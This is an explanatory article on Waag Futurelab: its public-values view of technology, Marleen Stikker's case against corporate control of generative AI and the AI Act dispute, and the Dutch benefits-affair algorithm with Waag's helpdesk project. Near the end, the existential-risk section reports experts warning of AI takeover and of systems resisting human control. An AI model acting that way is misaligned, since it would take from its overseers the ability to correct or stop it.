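# Waag Futurelab's critique of AI and its public programmes on algorithms

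## What Waag Futurelab is and what it means by public values

Waag Futurelab (Waag) is a research and design foundation in Amsterdam. Its staff of about sixty study technology and build prototypes with artists, scientists, civil servants and residents. They also teach, organise exhibitions and debates, and advise politicians. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of Waag's many subjects, along with social media, air-quality sensors, textiles, biotechnology and quantum computing. In all of these areas, Waag argues that people should design technology around public values. These are aims that a society shares, such as privacy, fairness, openness and autonomy, as opposed to the commercial aims of a technology's owner.

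### Origins and organisation

Waag came out of the Amsterdam internet culture of the early 1990s. It names De Digitale Stad ("the digital city") as its forerunner and describes it as the first public access portal to the internet, and as a social media platform before the idea of one existed. Marleen Stikker, a leading figure in that early public internet, founded Waag with Caroline Nevejan. Waag Futurelab's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025), gives the founding date as 1 December 1994 and the original name as Maatschappij voor Oude en Nieuwe Media (Society for Old and New Media). Stikker still directs the foundation. Stikker's book, whose Dutch title means "The internet is broken, but we can fix it", describes how the internet developed after De Digitale Stad. Waag thus criticises technology companies from the position of people who helped bring the public online and think the result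 went wrong.

The foundation works in the Waag, a fifteenth-century gatehouse on the Nieuwmarkt square where the surgeons' guild once dissected corpses before a paying crowd. Waag Futurelab's *Beleidsplan 2025* (2024), the policy plan behind its current grants, presents the foundation's work in similar terms, as the dissection of technology in public. It places the foundation's roots in hacker and maker culture and quotes the maker slogan "If you can't open it, you don't own it."

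Since January 2024 Waag has had three departments, for research, events and education. In 2024 the research department worked on most of the year's 65 projects, in three groups: Code (public values in technology), Life (ecology and the living environment) and Make (materials and making). Each group contains smaller labs. The most relevant to AI is the Future Internet Lab, part of Code, which investigates the algorithms that governments use and looks for alternatives to large technology companies' products. The names vary between documents. Waag counted twelve labs in 2021, and its agenda for 2025–2028 divides the research into five programmes, with most of the work on algorithms under "Public technology". In August 2026 Waag appointed Judith Veenkamp as research director to bring the programmes closer together.

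### The Future Lab role and who pays

In January 2021 the Dutch minister of Education, Culture and Science gave Waag the role of Future Lab, a category in the national scheme of four-year culture grants that also funds orchestras and theatre companies. The role brings money and standing but no authority over anyone's technology. Waag Futurelab explained at the time that a Future Lab develops future-oriented design and applies both design and technology to social problems. Under the regulation, a Future Lab's core task is to develop presentations about design and technology, combined with a programme on current social questions.

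Three organisations applied for the two Future Lab places in 2025–2028, according to the Raad voor Cultuur (2024), the council that advises the government on culture. Waag asked for €1,592,203. The council advised €1,192,203 in *Stichting Waag Society* (2024), and the government's list of awards, *cultuursubsidies 2025-2028*, shows the same amount for Waag and €587,697 for the other Future Lab, Next Nature Network. Amounts in this scheme are normally per year. The Amsterdam Fund for the Arts gave Waag a second four-year grant, for the full amount it requested.

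Waag also receives project money, from the European Commission among others. European research programmes and partnerships made up just over 30% of its project portfolio in 2024. Waag ended that year with a loss because its income fell short of the budget, but by then it had eliminated the negative equity it had at the start of the previous grant period.

Nearly all of this is public money, from the city, the state and the European Union. Waag therefore does not depend on the companies it criticises, but it does depend on governments, which it also criticises. The Raad voor Cultuur still praised Waag as a critical observer that also works on alternatives to big technology companies' products. But the council was judging Waag as a cultural institution, on artistic quality, social meaning and finances, not on whether it is right about AI.

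### Why Waag says technology is not neutral

Waag's website opens with the line "Technology is not neutral", and everything else builds on that premise. Waag Futurelab's *Research Agenda '25* (2026) adds that technology "is an expression of cultural and political values". The policy plan argues that technology is a product of culture like any other because people make it, and it does not come from a higher power or grow in nature.

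Waag Futurelab argues that the public is usually shut out of the design process in which designers, developers and investors decide what a product is for, which data it collects, what it does by default and how it makes money. These people bring their own interests and worldviews to the decisions, and the finished product passes their choices on to its users, most of whom never learn that there was a choice. Waag Futurelab's *The state of the digital public space* gives the example of a social media company that makes money by selling data. Such a company has a commercial reason to design for collecting more data, whatever its users would have preferred.

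Waag names the American theorist Donna Haraway as one influence here. Its *Research Agenda 2022* (2022) credits her work on "situated knowledge", the idea that all knowledge comes from a particular position, for the view that values, culture and power are inseparable from the making of knowledge and technology. One chapter of the agenda, "Staying with the trouble", shares its title with a book by Haraway.

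How such choices enter a computer system depends on the kind of system. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into a result. It can be as simple as a rule that selects every application above a certain amount for an extra check, and a reader can find the value judgement in that rule. Developers train generative AI systems on large collections of text, images or sound to produce new material of the same kind. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a generative AI system that produces text. Its developers shape which words it produces by choosing the training material and the behaviour they reward, rather than by writing out rules. This makes their value judgements much harder for an outsider to trace.

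Few people would deny that designers make choices and that these choices have effects. But Waag Futurelab goes further, holding that problems with AI arise primarily from the interests of owners and developers. It writes in its policy plan that when people warn of AI threatening humanity, the real threat is the unbridled power of the companies that own it. This does not follow merely from the claim that technology is not neutral. A system can also do harm, whoever owns it, because its data are poor or its makers do not understand how it behaves. Public bodies, including the Dutch government, have also built harmful systems. Waag partly allows for this by rejecting the choice between business and state control and calling for a larger share for civil society, meaning associations, cooperatives and residents' groups. But it still needs separate evidence for putting so much weight on ownership.

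### Whose values

Waag has no fixed list of public values. One chapter of the agenda mentions privacy, safety, autonomy and fairness, and another mentions openness, inclusivity and democracy. All of these concern the position of the person who uses the technology. Waag Futurelab's *Toolkit* sets the standard that people should count as free citizens rather than as consumers in a market or subjects of a state. The model is physical public space. Stikker (2025), in *Digital public spaces are essential to democracy but have eroded*, argues that shared places such as libraries, parks and squares let people exercise their rights because no private owner sets the terms. Waag wants the same to be true of places online.

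Shared values can conflict. For example, an investigator checking whether an algorithm treats one ethnic group unfairly may need data on ethnicity that would be kept out of the system to protect privacy. Waag acknowledges such conflicts and relies on value sensitive design, a method in which designers, from the start of a project, study the values of everyone the technology affects and look for ways to resolve conflicts between them.

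Waag believes the public should help decide what public values are. It argues that everyone has relevant knowledge, so residents should help to set the questions and design the solutions. But Waag admitted in its grant application that it struggles to reach a culturally diverse public, and the Raad voor Cultuur noted that audiences had shown little diversity even at presentations in Nieuw-West, Noord and Zuidoost, three districts outside the centre. The council concluded that Waag falls short of its own view that knowledge should also come from society. This shortcoming is more serious for Waag than for most cultural institutions, because an organisation that speaks for public values needs to have heard from the public. Waag has sometimes consulted more widely, as when it based a research agenda for AI on a study among a representative sample of the Dutch population.

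### The Public Stack

Software engineers use the word "stack" for the layers of technology that together make a service work, from the hardware at the bottom to the screen at the top. Waag's Public Stack extends the idea to layers that engineers tend to leave out. In the earlier version there were four:

- the foundational values from which a project starts
- the design process
- the technology itself
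- the way in which all of this positions people, as citizens, consumers or subjects

Waag Futurelab's *How do we fix a broken internet?* compares the internet to spekkoek, an Indonesian layer cake that tastes bad if one layer has failed. ClickNL's *Public Stack* defines the opposite of a Public Stack, a Private Stack, as one built around what a small group, such as investors, wants from it and how that group makes money from it.

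The Public Stack took shape in European research projects around 2019 and 2020. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, took it as inspiration for a "Democracy Stack", a proposal to build public digital infrastructure on democratic values.

The new agenda keeps the idea of layers, which now include hardware, software and business models, and adds six "dimensions" from which to question them. The first, power and representation, concerns who takes part in design. Waag wants civil society to be involved alongside companies and governments, and even asks whether nature and future generations have a voice. The second, assumptions, concerns what the participants believe about the world and how those beliefs show in the design. Waag complains that most development starts from economic or productivity goals.

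Under ownership, Waag looks for alternatives to private ownership, such as community ownership or open-source licences, which let anyone use and change the code. Governance is about who controls and oversees a technology once it exists. Under legislation and regulation, Waag wants fundamental rights to be the baseline of a design, with as little data collection as possible. It sees technology companies treating rules as an obstacle instead. Ecology, the sixth, covers the water, energy, raw materials, land and emissions that companies leave out of their accounts.

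Waag has described the Public Stack in two ways that do not obviously match. It calls the stack "a collection of technologies" on its page about the Future Internet Lab, but an assessment framework for existing technology and a guideline for new technology in the agenda. The two descriptions are compatible if the framework is a set of questions and the collection is the software that does well when assessed against them, or that people build because nothing on the market does.

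According to Waag Futurelab, its staff use open-source programs such as Nextcloud, Jitsi for video calls and Mastodon for social media, and use proprietary software only for finance and personnel. Waag also still posts on LinkedIn and Instagram to reach people, so some of the technology it uses has layers that don't meet the standard of the layer cake.

### An illustration: a city buys a chatbot

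In this invented case, a city wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about passports, parking permits and benefits. It buys one from a large technology company, which runs the underlying language model on its own servers. Using the six dimensions, the city would ask questions like these.

| Dimension | Questions for the city |
|---|---|
| Power and representation | Which residents helped decide what the chatbot should do? Did anyone take part who has trouble with forms, or with Dutch? |
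| Assumptions | Does the city count fewer phone calls as success, even if callers simply gave up? |
| Ownership | Who owns the model and the records of the conversations? Can the city take its data to another supplier? |
| Governance | Who notices a wrong answer, who can correct it, and where does a resident complain? |
| Legislation and regulation | Does the chatbot collect only the data it needs? What are a resident's rights if a wrong answer costs them a benefit? |
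| Ecology | How much energy and water does the service use, and would a better search page do the job? |

The city can answer some of these questions itself. For others, such as how much energy the model uses, it depends on what the supplier is willing to disclose. Waag's idea of digital autonomy concerns this kind of dependence. It means the ability of a person, organisation or country to choose and control the technology it depends on. In *Towards digital autonomy* (2026), a report on an event held that January, Waag calls such control a prerequisite for technology that serves a just society. One speaker at the event, Robert Keus, argued that real transparency about environmental impact requires control over the full stack of an AI service, which his AI company, GreenPT, sells.

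*Towards digital autonomy*, VU Amsterdam's account of the same event, reports that 20% of Amsterdam residents have difficulty with digital systems. Another panel at the event concluded that people should always be able to deal with a person, and that this option should not be second-rate. A city that accepted this conclusion would keep its telephone line and counter open, however good the chatbot.

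The choice is harder when the large company's chatbot answers better than one the city controls itself. Waag's six dimensions help identify what the city would gain or lose with each chatbot, but Waag doesn't weight them or set a passing score, so the city would still have to decide how many more wrong answers it would accept to keep its autonomy.

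## Waag's argument against corporate control of generative AI

Waag's case against the companies behind generative AI is largely the work of its director, Marleen Stikker, who made it in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The fullest version is her essay *AI en Big Tech*, written for the Dutch cultural policy journal Boekman. That September, she made the argument to universities in *Education sector should demand compensation from AI companies*, an interview with Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology.

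Waag argues that technology companies took the world's culture, languages and research as training data without asking. In its view, only a few companies could afford to do this, and they now control material that everyone made. Waag says that charging for the resulting tools undercuts the companies' promise to democratise art. It also criticises them for releasing the tools into schools, offices and social media without the trials that a medicine has to pass.

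### What the companies took

Stikker argues that generative AI turns the artwork into a tool. A composer's or painter's work becomes raw material, and anyone who can write a prompt can order something in the same style. In her essay she accuses Big Tech of spending twenty years appropriating what humanity made over centuries, including picture libraries, literature, scientific publications, computer code, private conversations and all the world's languages. Her main example is DeviantArt, an online art platform with many millions of works, which became training material for image generators such as Stable Diffusion without the artists' consent. In the interview she adds Waag's own website, which she says companies looted even though its Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use.

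Stikker makes two complaints in quick succession. The first is that the companies broke copyright law. In the second, Stikker asks whether language is not a common good, and whether a handful of firms should hold even the part of culture that anyone is free to use. This complaint would stand even if every court ruled for the companies, because nobody owns the copyright in Dutch and so no lawsuit can settle it.

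Stikker predicted years of court battles over copyright, and the results have been mixed. The DeviantArt case is more complicated than the essay suggests. In January 2023, three artists in California sued DeviantArt, along with the developers Stability AI and Midjourney, because the platform had launched its own image generator based on Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead, finding only that they were plausible enough to examine.

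Two other American cases got further, and federal judges in San Francisco ruled on both in the same week of June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of language models on books was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, but that the company had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle. In the other case, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against a group of authors, but said that they had made the wrong arguments and that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

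The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Lawyers disagree about whether this exception covers the training of generative models, and about whether a licence like Waag's counts as a reservation. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce. A week earlier the High Court in London had found that the Stable Diffusion model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.

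These rulings support part of the charge, since some companies took books from pirate libraries and some models retain protected text. But none of these courts held that training AI on published work without permission is always unlawful, although Stikker's talk of looting implies that it is.

### Who gains

The claim about power rests more on money than on copyright. Stikker argues that when a magazine's picture desk writes a prompt instead of hiring a photographer, the fee goes to Big Tech. She adds that these companies generally pay no tax and so contribute nothing to public arts funding. This is too sweeping, because they do pay tax, though often less than their critics think fair. Her forecast of lost income is better supported. NL Times reported on its *Artificial Intelligence* page in December 2025 that a fifth of freelance artists had lost income or work to AI. But a cheap image generator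 that no large company owned could have taken the same work from them, so the figure is better evidence that AI harms artists than that corporate ownership does.

The essay's weakest point is about paywalls. Stikker notes that the free version of ChatGPT was limited, outdated and less accurate, while the latest one cost €20 a month, and she compares this to professional software such as Photoshop. But artists have always paid for materials, and a tool can widen access without being free. Stability AI also let anyone download Stable Diffusion, one of the programs the essay names, and run it on a home computer. The paywall matters more as a sign of the owner's control. The owner can raise the price, withdraw a version or change what the free one does, and the artists whose work went into it have no say.

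Stikker sees a repeat of what happened to the internet. In 1994 a Dutch government plan recognised an online public domain for which the state bore a special responsibility. Nothing came of it, according to the essay, because governments of the 1990s trusted the market, and cultural institutions ended up depending on Instagram and YouTube to reach an audience. In a paper for the Dutch senate, *Big Tech en de weerbaarheid van democratische rechtsstaat*, Stikker (2025) extends the warning from culture to democracy and argues that the Netherlands has surrendered completely to Big Tech.

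### Medicines and software

In the interview Stikker asks why society lets companies release AI "without procedures and monitored trials". A drug maker has to run an extensive trial, follow the effects and answer to an ethics committee, and bodies such as the European Medicines Agency supervise the industry. She says nobody argues that we must adopt medicines at once or miss out. She repeated the comparison at a senate hearing in May 2025, transcribed in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2025). She told the senators that medicine was the only field with a decent way of introducing AI. Elsewhere, she said, AI was already in personnel software and schools before anyone had decided whether to allow it on the market.

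Others make the same comparison. CAIML's *A Public Statement on the EU AI Act* likened the Act to earlier rules for food, medicine and aviation, and a text published by the Eerste Kamer (2025) compares AI with aircraft, cars and medicines. The comparison works well enough as an argument that strict safety rules need not stop innovation.

Drug trials are hard to use as a model for an actual procedure for testing generative AI. A drug trial typically tests a fixed substance for a particular condition, against an outcome chosen in advance. A language model can draft letters, mark essays and answer questions about illness, and its developer may replace it within months. A trial might show that one version helps pupils with algebra without showing how it affects their writing. Some of the harm that worries Stikker, such as disinformation, also falls on people who never used the product, so a trial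 among users would miss it.

One partial solution is to test the use rather than the program. The EU's 2024 AI Act largely does this, with strict requirements for high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants. It requires documentation for general-purpose models and also safety evaluations for the most capable ones, but no authority has to approve a model before release. Stikker's complaint does apply to this lack of prior approval.

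Trials could also work against her other aim, because the largest companies can best afford them. At the senate hearing, the legal scholar Reijer Passchier reported that some authors think the EU's digital rules hurt small rivals more than Big Tech, though he still wanted the rules. Stikker replied that it depends on the rule, and that requiring open standards and systems that work together would let new companies enter the market and loosen the large companies' hold on customers. This seems right about open standards, but trials would burden a newcomer whatever standards it used.

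### Damages, a data commons and public money

In the interview, Stikker calls for control over how new technology enters society and says she does not want to ban AI.

Stikker suggests that universities could sue the companies for absorbing scientific knowledge on improper grounds and then marketing a flawed product that damages higher education and leaves universities with the costs. She says only that it would be interesting to explore whether a claim is possible. Such a claim would be hard to win. A university would have to prove a wrongful act, a loss and a link between the two, and academics have often signed their copyright over to publishers or chosen licences that permit commercial reuse. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but they compensate private individuals, so a university couldn't use them to recover the cost of redesigning its exams. Stikker also suggests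 that universities block the companies from collecting their material, as *The Guardian* had done. This is much easier than suing, but it can't recover what the companies already have.

In *The AI data commons*, Stikker goes further, briefly asking whether society should start working towards expropriating the companies' data collections and placing them under public supervision. She grants that this may be radical, but says AI's impact is too. She does not explain in the essay how this would work.

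The Dutch constitution allows expropriation only in the general interest, under rules set by statute and with compensation assured beforehand. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects property, including intellectual property. The state would therefore probably have to pay the companies for material that, on Stikker's account, they had no right to take. It would also face the same copyright problem as the companies, because photographers and authors would still hold the rights to their works in the collection. Many of the largest collections belong to American companies, which might not keep a copy in Europe. When a senator asked at the hearing about intervening in Big Tech's Dutch data centres, Passchier liked the idea of confiscating them and said that one can simply drive to the polder where they stand, but he expected an enormous international row.

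It is also uncertain whether the power lies in the data. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images. A German non-profit had compiled the list from the public web and published it for anyone to use. In that respect, the data behind Stikker's main example were already close to a commons. Even with such open data, a few companies pulled ahead, because training also takes chips, electricity and skilled staff. The AI Act already requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a general-purpose model, and lawmakers could also require them to share the data. This would be easier than expropriation, but rivals would still need the chips.

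By 2025 Stikker had a clearer idea of who should run a commons. In line with Waag's preference, she favoured civil society, and she reminded the senators that in the 1950s people organised such things through foundations, associations and trusts. Her example was the Dutch language. She thinks the country has handed it to American companies, and that the Dutch model GPT-NL is an underfunded attempt to regain some control.

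Stikker's proposal about public money faces the fewest obstacles. She objects that governments subsidise innovation by private companies without gaining any control over it, and she wants the results of public investment to stay public. A ministry could write that into its grant conditions, though this would not affect models that private investors paid for. Stikker points out that large-scale AI research now needs business funding, which a trade union, for instance, cannot match. If the state also funded more of the work, her proposal might widen the range of questions that researchers ask.

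### The fight over the AI Act

In July 2025 Stikker defended the existing AI Act against a proposed delay. The chief executives of more than forty European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, had asked the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. The newspaper Financieele Dagblad presented opposing views from Stikker and one of the signatories, Stef van Grieken of Cradle.

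Stikker (2025), in *By regulating AI we can prevent harm*, replied that clear rules help newcomers in a market that a few large players dominate. In her account, the Act's core provisions require companies to test AI thoroughly before selling it and give people a right to human oversight and an explanation when AI helps make decisions about them. She cited a YouGov survey in which most Europeans wanted stricter technology laws. She claimed that the medical sector introduces AI faster because it has a careful procedure, but gave no figures.

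Waag's introduction to the piece misleadingly describes the signatories as 44 chief executives of "big tech companies". heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counts 46 companies, forums and associations, among them Airbus and Lufthansa. Much of the pressure came from European industry, which doesn't fit a story of American technology companies against the European public. Stikker addresses this better in her own text, where she writes that Europe gains nothing if its companies adopt the same unethical business models and take money from the same investors.

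The Commission at first refused to delay the AI Act. According to Techzine's *EU sticks to AI Act timeline despite pressure from companies*, the duties for general-purpose models would start in August 2025 and those for high-risk systems a year later. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025* (2025) shows that in September the Dutch lower house rejected a motion to seek a temporary pause for some obligations.

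Two months later the European Commission changed course. Its *Voorstel voor een Verordening van het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2025) proposed amending the Act so that the high-risk duties would not apply until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most high-risk systems would get a delay of up to sixteen months, compared with the twenty-four that the executives wanted. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun. The proposal would therefore postpone much of what Stikker had praised, the testing and human oversight of high-risk systems.

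ALLAI's *Open Letter*, which Waag and several others signed, objected that the amendments endangered protections throughout the Act. Clingendael's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace?* (2026) warned that such reforms could serve American Big Tech rather than Europe's priorities. Stikker's view is similar, although the letter of July 2025 suggests that many European companies had their own reasons for wanting a delay.

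### Existential risk and human intelligence

Stikker divides critics of AI into two movements. One looks at present problems, such as whose data the companies use. The other warns that AI will subjugate humanity. She told Cursor that the second comes mostly from the industry, naming Sam Altman of OpenAI, and is mainly a form of advertising. She believes frightened people turn for help to the same companies that released the technology.

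She had some grounds for suspicion. While Altman was publicly calling for regulation, OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the draft AI Act, as *Time* magazine reported in June 2023. *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* (van Heezik, 2023) described other critics who thought that the lobby against existential risk mainly helped Big Tech.

But advertising was already a poor explanation for many of the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. At the same event Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Hinton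 and Christiano could be wrong, but they were not selling a model, and even a company that profits from a warning may be right.

Stikker's claim about intelligence has held up less well. "Human intelligence is many times more complex and ingenious than computing," she said in 2023, and she called the output of language models a sort of Reader's Digest of their sources. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A digest of existing texts could not have contained proofs that nobody had found. The brain may still be more complex than any computer, and a system can prove theorems without having wishes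 of its own. But Stikker used the comparison to dismiss the idea that AI could surpass people, which it has now done in parts of mathematics.

Her later statements do not revise either claim. She had answered "nonsense" in July 2023, in HUMAN's *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023), when the broadcaster asked whether AI might soon lead a life of its own. In May 2025 she told the senators that the "mystification" of AI served the business model of companies that had invested hundreds of billions in it. Her newspaper piece that July mocked the promise of a superintelligence that would cure all disease. All of this came before the proofs of autumn 2026. Waag's annual lecture that year, summarised in Waag Futurelab's *Re-watch the State of the Internet 2026 with Fieke Jansen* (2026), was about the effects of data centres on people and the planet. By October, warnings of human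 extinction were growing louder, according to HP/De Tijd's *Met een AI-brein kun je geen zin meer zelf afmaken* (2026).

Most of the argument about power holds without these two claims. Whether the companies had a right to their training data does not depend on how capable the models are, and the objection that a few owners set the terms for everyone else does not either. If anything, more capable AI strengthens this objection, because whoever controls the systems can do more with them.

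Existential risk is not a distraction from the question of who owns AI, because if the warnings are even partly right, a public body or a cooperative could lose control of a powerful system just as a company could. An AI data commons might also give more people the means to build one. Of Stikker's proposals, trials before release would do the most to address this risk, since testers could look for signs that a system resists control as well as for harm to students.

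## Waag's response to harm done by Dutch government algorithms

Waag aims most of its criticism at companies, but the Dutch state was responsible for the country's best-known case of harm involving an algorithm. In the benefits affair (*toeslagenaffaire*), the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits. Waag has published very little about the affair itself. It has responded mainly through projects that help residents and civil servants question the algorithms governments use.

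### The benefits affair

The childcare benefit dates from 2005. Parents estimated their income, and the tax authority's benefits service paid them in advance, then calculated what they should have received. The service was very strict about mistakes, according to the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024). Even a small irregularity, such as an unsigned contract or a wrong date of birth, could cost parents the whole benefit. Errors carried over from one year to the next, so some families had to repay more than €100,000.

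For a time, staff had instructions to assume intent or gross negligence whenever a parent owed more than €3,000, and these parents lost the right to a personal payment plan. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the unemployment, evictions and divorces that followed. Melissa Heikkila of Politico interviewed a mother who was a student with three children under six when she was billed more than €100,000. Her ordeal lasted nine years. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

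From 2013 to 2019, the service used a computer model to help choose which claims staff should check by hand. This is risk profiling, which means scoring or selecting people for checks based on characteristics thought to predict fraud or error. The service had hired the consultancy Deloitte to develop the model as a pilot. On 21 April 2013, a television programme reported benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria. Four days later, managers decided to speed up the model's introduction, and it went into use over the weekend before King Willem-Alexander's inauguration. Experienced staff picked the model's indicators, and nobody assessed its effect on privacy.

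For childcare claims, the indicators included income, being a single parent, and the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which can reveal that someone immigrated. The model also used nationality until October 2018. The Dutch Data Protection Authority called this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

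Another rule sent every application for more than €20,000 a year to the high-risk group. The tax authority had borrowed this idea from its checks on sales tax. But the state reimbursed most of low-income parents' childcare costs, so in practice the rule picked out the poorest families.

The model's original purpose was to find applications likely to contain mistakes. The service used it against fraud, although the model could not distinguish fraud from mistakes. In March 2013 the service was trying to recover €1.2 billion in benefits, of which only about 8% involved fraud or improper use. Nobody had tested whether the indicators predicted anything, and the model's selections reinforced themselves. If staff check more single mothers, they find more mistakes among them, and a model that learns from those results will select even more single mothers.

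### Discrimination or bad law

Amnesty concludes that using the model amounted to racial profiling. In its view, the tax authority assumed that foreigners were more likely to cheat and so suspected people who had given no cause for it. Amnesty also objects to the secrecy. Staff received a risk score without the reasons for it, and parents could not defend themselves against a system they knew nothing about. Amnesty wants the government to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity in this kind of scoring.

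The Tweede Kamer inquiry agrees that the model violated the right to equal treatment, but it traces the harm first to choices in law and enforcement. It blames the cabinet for badly designed laws, parliament for passing them and the courts for failing to protect people. The first large repayment demands date from 2008 to 2010, before the model existed, which supports this view. Staff also made harsh selections without the model. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, one of the parents, told the inquiry that her file contained conversations in which staff discussed punishing every parent at the same childcare provider.

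These two readings differ mostly in emphasis. Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. A fair model under the same rules would have spread the ruinous debts more evenly. Lenient rules would have prevented the bankruptcies, but the existing model would still have subjected some groups to unfair checks. How much of the harm resulted from the model is unknown. The inquiry could not reconstruct how it worked, because the ministry's files lacked its inputs and results. If the rules caused most of the harm, a project that helps people question algorithms would have addressed only part of the problem.

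### What Waag has said

The only direct comment from Waag that stands out is Stikker's remark, in a 2023 interview with Cursor, that victims of the affair "cannot access data or AI systems to monitor the government." She mentioned them as an example while discussing research funding. The remark extends her argument about corporate power to the state. She has a point about access, since even a parliamentary inquiry with legal powers to demand documents could not work out what the model had done. For the same reason, though, an AI system would have been of little use to the parents without the missing records.

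Waag had raised a similar concern about SyRI, a system that combined data from several government bodies to look for benefit fraud. *Algorithm says no*, Waag's article about ethical guidelines, pointed out that citizens did not know whether SyRI used their data or when it classed them as a risk. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. A coalition that included the trade union FNV and Privacy First, but not Waag, had brought the case. The coalition had no access to the system and won by arguing that such secrecy was itself unlawful.

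In late 2019 the interior ministry commissioned Waag to find out whether draft guidelines for government algorithms were useful to the people who had to apply them. For the study, *Algorithm*, Waag's researchers interviewed eight teams at the police and the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefits. Waag explicitly excluded the merits of the two organisations' algorithms from the study.

The research led to a workshop method, which Spierings (2021) describes in *Workshop*. Participants include a citizen, a manager, a programmer and the official who answers the phone, and they gather around a large sheet of paper. They begin with the law and the decision it requires, and ask what happens to someone if the decision is wrong. Then they trace the citizen's route through the system and mark who is responsible for each part, where people can find an explanation, and who would notice if something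 changed. The researchers had found that civil servants inside these systems could not oversee them either. The tax authority was among the organisations represented in the research.

Spierings published the method five months after the cabinet fell. He does not mention the affair, but he warns that errors become hard to tell from fraud once a system runs on an industrial scale. This is what went wrong at the benefits service. The opening question about wrong decisions would have been worth asking in April 2013. But the workshop is voluntary, and managers who put a model into use over a weekend probably would not have made time for it.

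### A helpdesk for algorithmic problems

In November 2025 Waag began Algo-Rights, a one-year project to develop a helpdesk for problems with government algorithms. Waag compares the helpdesk to Amsterdam's Meldingenkaart, which deals with problems in the city's public spaces. It argues that mistakes in the digital world often go unnoticed because nothing similar exists there.

The helpdesk's first users would be inclusion workers. These are the social workers, library staff, digital buddies and municipal staff who help residents with digital questions. Waag thinks they are often the first to see where people get stuck. They would report residents' experiences to the helpdesk, which would collect and investigate them. Waag does not specify what a report would contain. The helpdesk would also list the government organisations where people can request information about an algorithm, and explain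 why doing so can be worthwhile. Later, Waag wants to open the helpdesk to all residents and let them see earlier reports. It is also looking at how the municipality and the Data Protection Authority could build the approach into their own work. Waag has no power to make either of them answer a request or correct a decision.

The benefits affair shows why it helps to pool reports. Each family received its own letters and could easily believe it had made a mistake or had bad luck. Parents could compare their cases only after they came into contact with one another.

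Suppose, with invented numbers, that a librarian helps a single mother whom the city has asked three times in a year to prove her income. One such case is little evidence of a pattern. But over six months the helpdesk receives 60 similar reports, and 36 of them concern single parents. If single parents make up 20% of the people who receive this benefit, the expected number is about 12. Inclusion workers may see a higher share of single parents than the city does. If single parents make up 30% of the people they help with this benefit, the expected number rises to 18. The actual number is still twice as high, which is very unlikely to be chance.

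These reports would not prove that an algorithm was responsible, since an official's habits or a rule about irregular incomes could produce the same pattern. They also would not show how many single parents the city had left alone. Only the city has figures on everyone it checked, and the reports would give the helpdesk a good reason to ask for them.

Staff would get a better comparison by also checking a random sample of claims, because they could then see whether the claims a model selects really contain more errors. The benefits service, Dienst Toeslagen, has since adopted this idea in its policy on algorithms, which makes random samples the basis of its checks.

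A helpdesk looking for discrimination would face the conflict between fairness and privacy that Waag acknowledges. To detect the pattern in the benefits affair, it would have had to record people's nationality, which the tax authority had misused. Some residents may not want to disclose their nationality to a helpdesk with ties to the municipality.

It is doubtful whether the helpdesk has opened. The project was due to end on 31 October 2026, but after that date Waag's website still described the helpdesk as in development, and Waag does not seem to have announced a launch.

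Waag also cancelled a workshop planned for 25 June 2026, at which residents would have discussed the tool with staff of the municipality and the Data Protection Authority. The topics were what residents would want to know about an algorithm, how they would like to ask, and what answer they would expect. *Cancelled*, Waag's notice for the event, mentions lunch and a €75 voucher for participants but gives no reason for the cancellation. Waag may have consulted residents in other ways, but the workshop, planned for four months before the end of the project, was a chance to hear from the people the tool is for.

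### Algorithms that people do not know about

The main difficulty for any such helpdesk is that people cannot report an algorithm if they do not know it was used. The Nationale ombudsman's *Een burger is geen dataset* (2021) warned that citizens cannot always see or recognise when the government uses data and algorithms, and Waag says much the same on its page about Algo-Rights.

The helpdesk could partly avoid this problem by asking people what happened to them first and looking for the cause later. A parent in 2014 who did not know about the risk model could still have reported that the payments had stopped without explanation.

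This does not work when people are harmed by not receiving something. In the case Spierings describes, the UWV had to decide which unemployed people to invite for a supportive interview. An unnecessary invitation does almost no harm, but someone who needs an interview and is not invited may lose a lot. That person receives no letter, so they have nothing to show a librarian.

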